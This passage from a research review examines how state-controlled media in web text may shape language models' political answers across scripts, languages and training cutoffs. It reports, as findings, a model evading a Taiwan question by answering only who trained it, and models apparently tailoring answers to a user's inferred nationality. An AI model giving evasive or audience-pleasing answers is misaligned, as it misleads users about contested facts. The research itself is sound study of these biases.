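The gaps on 1989 were much smaller, at 0.13 and 0.10, although it is one of the most heavily censored subjects in China. Three pairs are too few to explain this, but it fits the weak results Yang and Roberts got for dissidents. The reason may be that the Chinese state publishes a rival account of Taiwan for models to learn, but mostly deletes text about 1989, which models can still learn about from other sources. If so, comparing scripts would detect propaganda better than deletion.

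### From script to state control

Ko also searched FineWeb-2, a public collection of multilingual web text, for a source of the gap. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese documents, 14.5% of the Simplified documents that mentioned Taiwan contained phrases typical of Beijing's position, compared with 3.9% of the Traditional ones. Terms that treat Taiwan as a state appeared in 4.5% of the Simplified documents and 11.4% of the Traditional ones. The contrast was about as strong among pages with the same kind of web address, such as .cn or .tw. There were also twice as many Simplified documents about Taiwan as Traditional ones, which may help explain why mainland usage appears in Traditional answers.

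More than four-fifths of the documents about Taiwan contained none of these phrases, and neither model was trained on exactly this collection. But the audit makes it plausible that the gap comes from web text. It doesn't show how much of that text the Chinese government is responsible for. Many mainlanders believe that Taiwan belongs to China and would write so without instructions, although state-controlled schools and media helped to form that belief. Comparing scripts holds the language fixed but doesn't solve this problem, which Yang and Roberts also left unsolved.

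Post-training is another possible source, since NVIDIA discloses that some of Bolt's post-training data came from models by Chinese developers, which may have passed on their own slant. But post-training may treat the two scripts more alike than it treats Chinese and English. When Ko asked Bolt in Chinese whether it supported Taiwan's independence, four of six answers said only that NVIDIA researchers had trained it. Bolt gave this answer to questions in both scripts but never to questions in English. Comparing the scripts would therefore cancel out this kind of evasion, which would affect a comparison of Chinese with English.

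Converting the characters also can't prevent a model from guessing where the user lives and adjusting its answer. Researchers could test this by keeping the script fixed and stating in the prompt that the user lives in Shanghai or Taipei. If the stated city changed the answers as much as the script does, the gap between scripts would be better evidence of how the model adapts to its users than of which text it draws on.

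### Other languages with two standards

Other languages could help separate the effects of script, region and government. Serbian may be the most useful because people in Serbia write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a program can convert one to the other almost letter for letter. The same government is responsible for the media in both alphabets, so a gap between a model's answers in the two would suggest how much script, tokens and the choice of websites matter. Serbian and Croatian allow the opposite comparison, since both can use Latin letters but the governments differ, although some words would have to change as well.

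Comparing Brazilian and European Portuguese could serve as a placebo test for regional culture. Neither Brazil's government nor Portugal's dictates the news, so differences between answers in the two varieties would show how far answers can diverge without state control of the media. Hindi and Urdu are similar in conversation, but they are less suitable for this comparison because they use different scripts and draw their formal vocabulary from different languages, Hindi from Sanskrit and Urdu from Persian and Arabic. A political question would have to be translated, which brings back the errors this design is meant to avoid.

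Ahmed and colleagues suggest studying Arabic, whose dialects vary between countries with different censorship. But newspapers across the Arab world use much the same formal Arabic, while the dialects appear mostly in conversation and on social media. A model prompted in Egyptian dialect might therefore draw more on what Egyptians say to one another than on what their state media publish.

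## Languages shared across borders or written largely in exile

More than 20 countries use Arabic, and each government controls at most part of what people write in it. Iran has more Persian speakers than any other country, but emigrants and foreign broadcasters also publish in Persian, outside the control of Iran's censors. If state-controlled text makes a model's answers more favorable to a government, the effect should be weaker in these languages than in a language used almost entirely in one country.

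This prediction allows a dose-response test. If a drug works, patients who take more of it usually improve more, up to a point, and that pattern is harder to attribute to other causes than a single difference between treated and untreated patients. For a language, the dose is the share of its text that one state writes or controls.

The simple model of mixing shows what to expect. Suppose that a state supplies a share s of the text about itself in a language. Let its text have a tilt of T(state) and everyone else's a tilt of T(others), where higher values are kinder to the government. With w and v again standing for the weight that target-language and English answers give to that language's text,

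gap = (w − v)·[s·T(state) + (1 − s)·T(others) − T(English)].

This example uses invented values of 0.5 for w − v, 0.8 for T(state) and 0 for T(English). If the other writers are neutral people in neighboring countries, the gap falls from 0.36 to 0.20 as the state's share of the text falls from 90% to 50%. If they are hostile exiles with a tilt of −0.4, the gap falls from 0.34 to 0.10 over the same range, and it disappears when exiles write two-thirds of the text. As in the 37-country comparison, a confound could produce this pattern only if it also grew with the dose, which here is the state's share of the text.

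### Vaccine schedules in 56 languages

Waight and colleagues report a test of this kind on childhood vaccines in their supplement. They chose vaccines because health ministries resemble state media in some ways. Few other official sources cover a ministry's vaccination schedule, and the ministry repeats the same wording in many places.

They collected the vaccination schedules of 59 countries with 56 main languages, mostly from the World Health Organization. This gave 1,128 recommendations, each for one dose of one vaccine in one country. For each recommendation, they asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in the country's main language, how many months old a child should be when getting that dose, and required a single number as the answer. Where a country recommends a range of ages, they counted the earliest month as correct.

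Scoring a number doesn't require an AI judge, and neither the politeness of a language nor a flattering translation can affect the score. The standard is also strict, since an answer one month off counts as wrong. Translation can still cause errors, for example in the name of a vaccine.

The models mostly gave the ages recommended in the United States. Where both the country and the United States recommended a dose, GPT-4 gave the American age 77.8% of the time, GPT-4o 68.8% and Opus 64.8%. These figures overstate American influence because many countries recommend the same ages as the United States. But even where the country's recommendation differed, the models gave the American age 50.8% (Opus) to 68.8% (GPT-4) of the time.

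The most likely reason is the amount of English text. Gaber and colleagues found a transfer rate of 5.9% in their larger English–Arabic model. At that rate, 17 English pages about the American schedule would count as much as one local page about the national schedule. Parenting websites in other languages may also repeat American advice, so some of the American answers may have come from local text.

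Where a country's schedule matches the American one, a correct answer doesn't show which schedule the model learned. Waight and colleagues therefore tested the effect of language exclusivity using only the 487 recommendations that differ from the American ones. GPT-4o's estimated chance of giving the country's own recommended age rose from about 8% at 60% exclusivity to 16.8% at 98%, and American answers became correspondingly less common. The pattern held when the researchers kept only one country per language, and when they kept only doses due in the first year of life, for which an answer in months is most natural.

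The theory predicts this response, but exclusivity also makes it easier to guess where a user lives. The question doesn't name a country, but a parent who asks in Japanese almost certainly lives in Japan, whereas one who asks in Spanish could live in any of about 20 countries. A model that guessed the user's country and gave that country's schedule would do better at high exclusivity, even if it had learned every schedule from English pages. In several cases the models cited the country's health ministry without being asked. Waight and colleagues see this as a sign of the ministry's influence, but a model that guessed the country might do the same.

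Naming the country in the prompt would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could ask about Japan's schedule in English and about Brazil's in Japanese. If models described Japan's schedule as accurately in English as in Japanese, the effect of a Japanese prompt would come more from indicating where the user lives than from drawing on Japanese text.

Countries that have a language largely to themselves may also tend to be wealthier and have more text online. Japan and Italy, for example, each have such a language, and both publish a great deal about health. A guess will also sometimes match the national schedule by chance, because schedules concentrate on a few ages, such as two, four and 12 months. A placebo comparison could measure how often this happens by scoring the answers in one language against the schedule of a country that speaks another.

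As in the 37-country study, the number of countries matters more than the number of questions, and here there are at most 59 countries. Only 12 of the 59 had exclusivity of 60% or less, so there is little evidence about what happens when a state's share is low.

### Territorial disputes

Questions about who owns a piece of land also have short answers, but governments publish conflicting ones. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, built an early test from Wikipedia's list of territorial disputes. For each of 251 territories, they asked which claimant it belongs to, in English and in the claimants' languages, 49 languages in total. They translated the wording of each question separately from the names of places and countries, to reduce the risk that the translation program would add its own political slant.

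Of the disputed territories, 161 had a single identifiable country in control. GPT-4 named that country 76.9% of the time when asked in that country's language, and 63.2% when asked in the languages of rival claimants. For Crimea, it answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian. For the Golan Heights, it answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic.

GPT-4's gap of 13.7 points grew to 20.3 when the model had to begin its answer with "As a citizen of" the claimant country, and shrank to 6.9 when it had to begin with "As a UN peacekeeper". A few words increased or reduced the gap by about half without any change in the training data, so part of the original gap may come from what a language suggests about the user. Post-training also reduced the gap in BLOOM, an open model, from 34.7 points before it was trained to follow instructions to 18.2 afterward, though its pretraining text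 was the same.

Some claimants, such as Japan, have a language almost to themselves, while others, such as Morocco and Argentina, share theirs with many countries. The gap should be larger for the first group if a state's share of the text matters. The averages combine the two groups, but the questions are public, so others could compare the groups.

Later results match language to country less consistently. Six governments claim the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. According to *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), GPT-4o assigned them to China when asked in simplified or traditional Chinese, and to Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese, English, Malay or Tagalog, although Malaysia and the Philippines also claim some of the islands. Much of the Philippine press is in English, so Tagalog text may contain little about the Philippine claim.

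*A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) found that the language of the question had the most influence on factual answers. The model's main training language mattered more on disputes such as Dokdo, islets that South Korea holds and Japan calls Takeshima, especially when the dispute involved the country the model came from. Comparing one model's answers across languages would miss a slant from its main training language if that slant were equally strong in every language.

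The method also fails when both sides of a dispute speak the same language. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) translates questions about the Aegean islands into both Turkish and Greek, but Qatar and the neighbors that blockaded it all speak Arabic, so an Arabic answer to a question about the blockade would draw on text from both sides.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li and colleagues directly varied the mix of state media that a model reads, though in documents supplied with the question rather than in training data. They gave four models, including GPT-4o, questions about disputed territories along with state media articles. In one version, the articles came from the country where the question's language is spoken, as if one government dominated that language. In the other, they came from all the claimants. Every model's answers depended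 less on the language of the question when the sources were mixed.

This matches the prediction, but the design partly guarantees the result, because questions in different languages drew on the same articles in the mixed version. A model may also treat a document it is given differently from text it learned in training. The researchers could not fully explain why the largest differences between languages came when models read a single government's articles in English. English-language state media may be more slanted, or text in English may influence the models more.

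### National claims to inventions

Disputes over who invented something offer another measure of dose, because countries differ in how much they promote their own candidates. Russians credit the radio to Alexander Popov and honor him every year on Radio Day. *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent models on 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages. The models mentioned Popov in 85% of their answers in Russian and 48% of those in other languages. Across all claimants, asking in the language of a claimant's country multiplied the odds of a mention by 1.80.

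Guey and colleagues counted up to eight forms of commemoration for each claimant, such as a holiday, a banknote or a place in school curricula. Each additional form increased the effect of language on the odds by about 11% (95% confidence interval 1% to 22%). But language also had an effect for some claimants with none of these forms. Choe Yun-ui, a Korean printer, gained 11 percentage points in Korean. Jost Bürgi, a Swiss pioneer of logarithms, gained 9 in German, although most people who write in German are not Swiss.

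People evidently write about their compatriots even without a government campaign. They could do the same for their political institutions, so a gap between languages alone does not show how much a state contributed. The increase with commemoration is better evidence of this, though governments may choose to commemorate people who were already popular.

The odds still rose by a factor of 1.49 for claimants whose languages use the Latin alphabet, so script was not the main reason for the effect. The researchers also adjusted for the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question, which only reduced the factor from 1.59 to 1.50 in that analysis. However, the length of one encyclopedia article is a crude measure of how much is written about someone in a language.

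### Russian, Ukrainian and English

Russian is a good test of whether a state has less influence on a model's answers when many people outside the country write in its language. Ukrainians, Kazakhs and many others write in Russian, as do journalists who have left Russia, while Ukrainian has far fewer writers outside Ukraine. The Russian government can censor media at home, but it can't keep opposing accounts of the war in Ukraine out of Russian-language training data. A model's answers in Russian should therefore favor the Russian government less than they would if only people in Russia used the language.

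Early comparisons mostly concerned what chatbots refuse to say or get wrong. In *The Silence of the LLMs*, Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard about political figures and issues in Russian, Ukrainian and English. The chatbots differed considerably in how they withheld political information or made false claims. Refusals are weak evidence about training text, since they probably come from rules that the companies added later.

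*LLMs as information warriors?* (2024) put 28 questions about Kremlin disinformation to chatbots, such as whether Nazis control Ukraine and whether Ukraine committed genocide in the Donbas. Each question had a reference answer, so the researchers could score accuracy rather than tone, as in the vaccine audit. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested open-weight models in Russian, Ukrainian and English on five groups of Russian narratives, all of which depend on denying that Ukraine is a distinct nation. The researchers reasoned that training text in the three languages probably gives different accounts of history and politics.

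Li and colleagues found such differences in state media. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it. The Russian- and Ukrainian-language collections were similar in size, with about 430,000 extracted facts each, but the English collection had 215,984 articles from Russian state outlets and only 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. English is therefore not a neutral reference for this war, although articles from other English-language sources greatly outnumber both sets.

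*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether the language of a prompt, without any instruction to take on a nationality, is enough to reproduce geopolitical divisions in a model's answers. It includes languages other than those of the two sides in a conflict. The broad pattern it reports appeared in all three models and did not depend on any single pair of statements. The study suggests that information warfare may spread both sides' narratives into other languages, where models could learn them.

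Divisions between languages don't show how much any government contributed to them. If most people in a country sympathize with one side, a free press there could produce the same slant as a controlled one. To test whether a government contributed, researchers would have to trace the narratives in the training text and separate them from what local writers already believed.

### Persian, Turkmen, Tibetan and Uyghur

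Speaker counts are a poor measure of a government's influence when emigrants write more per person than speakers at home. Suppose 3% of a language's speakers live abroad and each publishes 20 times as much on the open web as a speaker at home. Emigrants would then write 38% of the text. A language could have an exclusivity of 97%, easily enough for inclusion in the 37-country study, even though the government's opponents supplied over a third of the text models learn from.

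The imbalance may be especially large where the state restricts both publishing and internet access, as in Turkmenistan. Most Tibetan and Uyghur speakers live in China and can't publish freely, while exiles and foreign-funded broadcasters can. Li and colleagues measured how much text in these languages comes from state media of any country:

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
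|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 58.8 million | 0.9% | 78.1% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Tibetan | 161,000 | 4.4% | 97.9% |
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |

The last column counts US-funded broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia as controlled, so it does not show how much comes from the home government. In 2025, the database behind these labels reclassified the agency that funds these broadcasters, and Li and colleagues applied the new label to earlier years as well. A Radio Free Asia report on detention camps and a Chinese state report denying that the camps exist would both count as controlled. Many of the remaining Turkmen and Uyghur pages come from unlabeled outlets.

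The figures probably also miss much of the foreign-funded text. In the published example of the agency's entry, the address for Radio Free Asia leads only to its English section, which would leave out its Uyghur and Tibetan pages. The entry also doesn't list the separate names and addresses under which Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty publishes in Persian and Turkmen. If the full database has the same gaps, these pages count as ordinary web text. That would help explain why Li and colleagues found only 208,000 non-English pages from US state media, compared with 991,000 from Serbia's.

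No published study appears to have used the cuts to US-funded broadcasters since 2025 to test whether less of their text changes models' answers.

A useful measure of dose would count only pages about the government in question and would separate those written by that government, other governments, exiles and everyone else. For Persian, it would also have to separate Iranian writers from Afghan ones. State media supply less than 1% of Persian pages, but they could still dominate coverage of a provincial court that few people abroad write about.

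Tibetan and Uyghur have only about 160,000 pages each, so a model may answer in those languages mostly from what it learned in Chinese or English. The weight w would then be low, and even a large share of state text might have little effect on the answers. Comparing Uyghur with Persian would therefore mix the effect of the government's share of the text with the effect of how much the model relies on that text.

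Comparing topics within one language would avoid this problem. Exiles probably write a lot about political prisoners and national leaders but much less about local administration, which official sites cover routinely. If training text determines the answers, a model asked in Persian should favor the Iranian government more on subjects that exiles neglect. Researchers would still need to subtract the gap between the same topics in English answers, since governments may also be better at running local services than at respecting political rights.

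## Training cutoffs as natural experiments

A model can't learn from text published after its training cutoff. Developers choose cutoffs for their own reasons, so researchers can treat them as another natural experiment. If a model can answer a question about the month before its cutoff but not a similar one about the month after, it may have learned the first answer from its training data. This comparison needs no translation, and differences in politeness between languages can't affect it.

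### A jump at the cutoff, or a difference between models

In one design, called regression discontinuity, researchers sort questions by date and check whether a model's score drops abruptly at its training cutoff. Questions from neighboring months should be about equally hard, so a sudden drop suggests that the earlier text was in the training data. This works only if researchers know the cutoff date and nothing else about the questions changes at that point.

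The other design, difference-in-differences, puts the same questions to two models with different cutoffs. In this invented example, model A's training data end in December 2023 and model B's in December 2024:

| | Questions from 2023 | Questions from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% correct | 40% correct |
| Model B | 80% correct | 65% correct |
| B minus A | 10 points | 25 points |

Both models could have learned the 2023 answers, so B's lead of 10 points on those questions reflects its greater general ability. Only B could have learned the 2024 answers. The estimated effect of the 2024 text is

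(B − A on new questions) − (B − A on old questions) = 25 − 10 = 15 points.

The new questions may be harder, but they are harder for both models, so the subtraction removes their difficulty. The subtraction assumes that without the 2024 text, B's score would have dropped by 30 points, as A's did (the parallel trends assumption). If B copes better with hard questions, its score might have dropped by only 25 points without the text, and the true effect of the text would be 10 points.

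### Programming problems and forecasts

In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) explicitly treated the September 2021 training cutoff of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as a natural experiment to test whether the models could solve programming problems or had memorized published solutions. They used 6,738 problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it, all from Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests. As a rough measure of exposure, they counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub.

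Before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of this count raised the odds that GPT-4's program passed a test by 4.5%, after adjusting for the problem's difficulty. After the cutoff, the estimate was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4% to 1.4%. This is stronger evidence than a drop in scores would be, because the later problems act as a placebo comparison. If popular problems were easier for reasons unrelated to training data, they should also be easier after the cutoff.

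The evidence for GPT-3.5 is weaker, because its estimate fell only from 2.5% to 1.4%, which could be due to chance. Roberts and colleagues also tested both models on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles for programmers. The association with GitHub was much larger there before the cutoff, at 47.8% for GPT-4. It necessarily disappeared afterward, because neither model solved any of the later puzzles, which left no variation to explain.

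*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied both designs to newer models and about 470 questions from forecasting tournaments. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's worsened by about 0.17 at its cutoff, around January 2025. If the questions had become harder overall, both models' scores would have worsened at the same time.

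Only DeepSeek could have learned the answers to questions from the last quarter of 2024, and it scored 0.136 on them, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1 (lower is better). On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, at 0.23 against 0.21. The difference-in-differences is therefore about 0.09. Human forecasters found the old and new questions almost equally hard, scoring 0.232 and 0.243, while the models' average score worsened from 0.11 to 0.24.

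Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap between old and new questions. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because these topics get so much coverage. So researchers can't recreate an earlier cutoff just by asking a model to ignore what it has learned since.

Other recent studies found little or no drop:

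- *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) found no sharp change at the cutoff in forecasts for prediction markets. Before the cutoff, though, all four Claude models forecast heavily traded markets at least as well as obscure ones, and after it they did worse on the heavily traded ones. That pattern fits memory of prominent events.
- *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, found that 14 of 15 models did at least as well on material from after their cutoffs. For GPT-5.4, however, there were only three later questions.
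- *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) found that average pass rates on data science tasks fell by 3.5% after June 2024. It had only 96 later tasks and used the same date for every model, although some of the newer models had probably learned from later text.

### Why a missing drop proves little

The wording of the questions can decide whether a model's performance drops after its cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) wrote two kinds of questions from the same mathematics and physics papers. When models had to fill in words missing from a paper's summary, most did worse on papers from after their cutoffs, by 3.5 to 5.3 percentage points in one set of three models. But on multi-step problems that another AI model had written from the papers' theorems, eight models did better on the later papers, by an average of 2.2 points. Rewriting a set of programming problems while keeping their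 solutions the same also removed a drop that earlier research had reported.

The lack of a drop did not mean that the papers were missing from the training data. Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers that they knew were in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and estimated which of 10,000 training documents most affected its answers. The source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time for questions with missing words and 17.5% of the time for the rewritten questions.

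*LeakScale* (2026) suggests that the effect of training on a question can survive rewording. It trained pairs of add-ons to the same model, each on questions that the other had not seen, and compared accuracy on each question with and without exposure to it. Exposure raised accuracy by an average of 6.3 points under one kind of rewording and 4.1 under another. But training an add-on with a small set of questions probably has a much stronger effect than adding one web page to the pretraining data.

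This matters for political answers because they don't closely match any particular sentence in the training data. A question about whether a country's courts are fair is more like the rewritten problems than like a sentence with a missing word. State media could influence the answer without producing a visible jump at the cutoff.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

A developer's stated cutoff may also be the wrong date to use. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. They measured how well various open models predicted each version, and called the date of the best-predicted version the effective cutoff. For models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, the effective cutoff was March 2020, as expected. The RedPajama models were trained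 on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but their effective cutoff was in mid-2019.

Cheng and colleagues found two reasons in the training data. New releases of Common Crawl contain many old pages, and programs that remove duplicates miss copies with small differences. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023. A Falcon model trained without Wikipedia's own site still predicted article versions from around January 2020 best, because other websites had copied the articles.

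A stated cutoff therefore gives the date of the newest text, but not the period that dominates the training data. For politics, the lag between the two could be long, because a government's old articles stay online after it loses control of the media. Cheng and colleagues used English text, and the lag may differ in languages with fewer new pages.

Post-training can create a cutoff of its own. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that estimates cutoffs from questions about dated events, found that Grok 4's accuracy fell in late 2024 just as its refusals rose sharply. Developers often train models to decline questions about events after a certain date, which could cause a sudden drop in accuracy even if the training data included some later text. OpenAI acknowledged, for example, that GPT-4's training had included a small amount of data from after its cutoff.

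The model behind a product name can change. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave its cutoff as January 2026, but on several days gave August 2026. Its assessments of presidential actions and proposed reforms changed on exactly those days. Newer training text may have caused the change, but a different version of the model could also have had different post-training. Researchers who compare cutoffs should record the date of every answer and ask the model for its cutoff each time.

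### Differences between old and new text

Membership inference is the attempt to work out from a model's behavior whether a particular text was in its training data. Researchers often test such methods on old texts that were probably in the training data and new texts that couldn't have been. But texts from different periods differ even if no model has been trained on them, and *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed how easily this can mislead researchers.

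Das and colleagues sorted the texts without querying any model. On a set of Wikipedia articles, a simple program that looked only at which words appeared identified 94.7% of the old texts while mislabeling 5% of the new ones. The best method that used a model identified 43.2% at the same error rate. Shortening the interval between old and new texts reduces the differences in their wording but doesn't eliminate them. Scientific papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label used in submissions to a conference that month.

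A drop at the cutoff could therefore come from a change in what people write about. Asking two models the same questions largely solves this problem because the text is identical for both.

Another problem is that training on some texts also affects how a model handles similar texts it has never seen. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared two training runs of OLMo 2 that started from the same random state and differed only in selected documents. Adding a scientific paper to the training data improved the model's prediction of that paper by 0.023 units per token more than its prediction of a matched paper it had not seen. But papers that neither run included also became easier to predict, by 0.042 units.

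For propaganda, this kind of spillover may be the main effect. A model trained on years of praise for a government's courts may also praise a judicial reform that it first encounters in a prompt. State media would then also influence answers about events after the cutoff, so comparing them with answers about earlier events would understate that influence. The design suits facts better than attitudes, since a model can extend an attitude to new cases but usually can't guess a new fact.

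### Newer models and web search

Comparing two models avoids some of these problems, but a model with a later cutoff usually also differs in post-training, size and data mix. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) describes cutoffs as almost perfectly collinear with model identity, meaning the two vary together so closely that their effects are hard to separate. In the study, seven models rated 13 qualities, such as positive tone and political risk, in 1,946 earnings calls from 2024, where company executives answered investors' questions.

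Two of the models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, had cutoffs in mid-2024. The researchers could therefore compare each model's ratings of calls from before and after its cutoff, and use the other five models to subtract changes that affected all models over the year. DeepSeek's ratings moved away from the average of the other models by about 4% of their usual distance from it, and Qwen's did not move noticeably. Models with the same cutoff did not agree more than others. The cutoff may have explained so little because the models were given the full text of each call. The same design would suit political questions if several models have cutoffs within the period of interest.

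Models' political answers can change for unknown reasons, so it is important to compare a model with itself. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok changed which users it answered and what positions it took between releases. Outsiders could not tell whether its developer, xAI, had intended this. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) recorded sudden, lasting changes, some with no clear cause, in the answers of models without web access.

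Researchers need to turn web search off, because it lets a model read pages published after its cutoff. This is easier through an API than in a consumer chatbot. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) asked two models 115 legal questions that required knowledge of the law from after their cutoffs. Without other sources, ChatGPT 5.1 scored about 0.2 out of 1 for its legal reasoning and for applying the right version of the law, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.1. With web search, the models' scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.67 across the measures. Search can also bring new state media articles directly into the answers, and *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that AI systems cite such outlets disproportionately in local languages.

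### Stronger versions with open models

Some open models allow much cleaner comparisons because researchers know exactly when each text entered training. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the training data, its order and copies of each model saved throughout training. They compared passages from the training data with passages that the developers had held back:

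effect = (change in prediction of trained passages) − (change in prediction of held-back passages).

They measured each change from just before the model trained on the passages to some later point. A model gets better at predicting all text during training, and the second term removes this general improvement. The parallel-trends assumption is much more plausible here than for two commercial models, because the developers shuffled the passages randomly.

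Larger models memorized more and retained it longer, while the smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no lasting memorization. At the end of the first pass through the data, the effect of many earlier passages was no longer detectable, and the most recent passages had the strongest effect. If a commercial developer puts its newest text at the end of training, that text could have more influence than its volume suggests, which would partly offset the lag that Cheng and colleagues found. But these results cover only the prediction of exact passages, and opinions may persist differently.

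*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) uses an almost ideal setting for regression discontinuity. Programs that split text into tokens commonly rank the possible tokens and keep those above a chosen position, such as the first 32,000. A sequence of letters just inside the limit becomes a single token, while a similar sequence just outside is split in two. The limit is arbitrary and exactly known, unlike the cutoff date of a commercial model.

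The researchers trained their own models and compared sequences on either side of the limit. Having its own token made a sequence about 17 times as probable in a model with 57 million parameters, and about 2.7 times as probable in one with 850 million. The experiments used English, but they suggest that a model may use a political term less often in one script than in another partly because the term takes more tokens there, regardless of what the training text contains about it.

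### Following one language through a change in media control

It is hard to separate the effect of media control from other differences between countries by comparing languages. Following one language over time would hold many of these differences fixed. If a government loses control of the press, models trained on later text should describe that government less favorably in the national language, relative to English, than earlier models did.

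No published study appears to have done this yet. The closest may be *KoAGE* (2026), which did not concern politics or media control but tested models on new Korean words from before and after their training cutoffs. Models knew a word better if it had appeared in more documents. Among words that had appeared in the same number of documents, they knew older ones better. Even for words, the cutoff did not cleanly separate what models understood from what they didn't, because they could guess the meaning of some later words from their parts.

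Hungary is a candidate. Its government changed in 2026 after 16 years under Viktor Orbán, whose allies controlled much of the press. Researchers could ask older and newer models from the same developer about the record of Orbán's government, in Hungarian and English. The questions should be about the past, because "the government" now refers to different people. Asking the same questions in languages such as Finnish and Danish would show how much answers changed for other reasons. With R as the favorability rate,

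effect = [R(Hungarian, new) − R(Hungarian, old)] − [R(other languages, new) − R(other languages, old)].

Suppose the rate falls from 65% to 55% in Hungarian and from 52% to 50% in the other languages. The estimate is then a fall of 8 points, the difference between the two declines. Each rate already compares the target language with English in the same model, so if a developer made all answers about Orbán more critical, the effect would largely cancel out.

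It is probably too early for this test. Even a model with a cutoff in August 2026 would have only a few months of Hungarian text from after the change, and 16 years of text from before it. A more basic problem is that voters removed Orbán's party because many of them had turned against it, and they would have written more critically about it even if control of the media had stayed the same. The comparison would count this change in opinion as an effect of the change in media control.

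Poland offers more text. A new government replaced the management of the public broadcasters in December 2023, and models exist with cutoffs before and well after that date. But this change also followed an election, which makes it hard to separate the effect of media control from that of public opinion. A coup would make this easier. In Myanmar, the army seized power in February 2021 and shut down independent news outlets, and most Burmese speakers live in the country. However, few models with cutoffs before the coup can write usable Burmese.

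Researchers could avoid the differences between commercial models by training two copies of an open model, one on web pages collected before the change and one on pages collected after. The 118 million state media articles that Li, Haider and colleagues collected from 136 countries might help date the change in coverage. To separate the effect of media control from that of public opinion, researchers could also train a third copy on the later pages without the outlets that changed hands. If its answers were as critical of the old government as the second copy's, changes at those outlets would not explain the shift.

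A single closed model also allows a simpler test. Researchers could describe two similar laws in a prompt, one from before the model's cutoff and one from after it, and ask the model to assess each in Hungarian and in English. Politeness, translation and post-training should affect the assessments of both laws about equally. If the Hungarian answer is more favorable than the English one only for the earlier law, training text about that law is the likely reason. If the Hungarian answer is more favorable by the same amount for both laws, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have learned a general attitude from earlier Hungarian text and applied it to the new law.

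## Other explanations for differences between languages

If a model describes a government more favorably in the national language than in English, and neither the translation nor the AI judge caused the difference, state-coordinated media are still only one possible cause. People may write warmly about their country without direction from the state, and a model may infer a user's nationality and produce answers likely to please them. Post-training may have affected the model's behavior differently in different languages, and some developers set their own limits on political answers. A model that searches the web may also repeat what is on the pages it finds. Several of these causes could operate at once, so the most useful tests estimate how much each one contributes.

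### Sincere opinion and culture

If people everywhere liked their own country, answers in the national language would be more favorable for Sweden as well as for Vietnam. The 37-country study found no such difference for the countries with the freest press. Sincere opinion can therefore explain the results only if people write more favorably about their institutions where the press is less free. That is possible, since a government can restrict the press and still be popular, for example after years of rapid economic growth.

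Patriotic writers and state media could both make a model's Chinese answers more favorable to China. We can't tell which is responsible by asking about other countries, because patriots have no special reason to praise a foreign government. Waight and colleagues had nine research assistants compare GPT-3.5's answers to Chinese and English prompts. When the question was about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favorable 75.3% of the time. When it was about something else, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is no different from guessing. This pattern is consistent with either explanation.

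A broader version of this explanation is that text in each language reflects its speakers' culture. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave GPT a large set of measures from cultural psychology in Chinese and English. Its answers in Chinese put more weight on relationships and the context of events, while those in English put more on the individual and on analyzing things separately. MIT Sloan, where Lu works, reports the same shift in ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Censors have little reason to care whether people attribute behavior to character or to the situation, so if the shift is real, the language of a prompt can change answers for reasons unrelated to state media.

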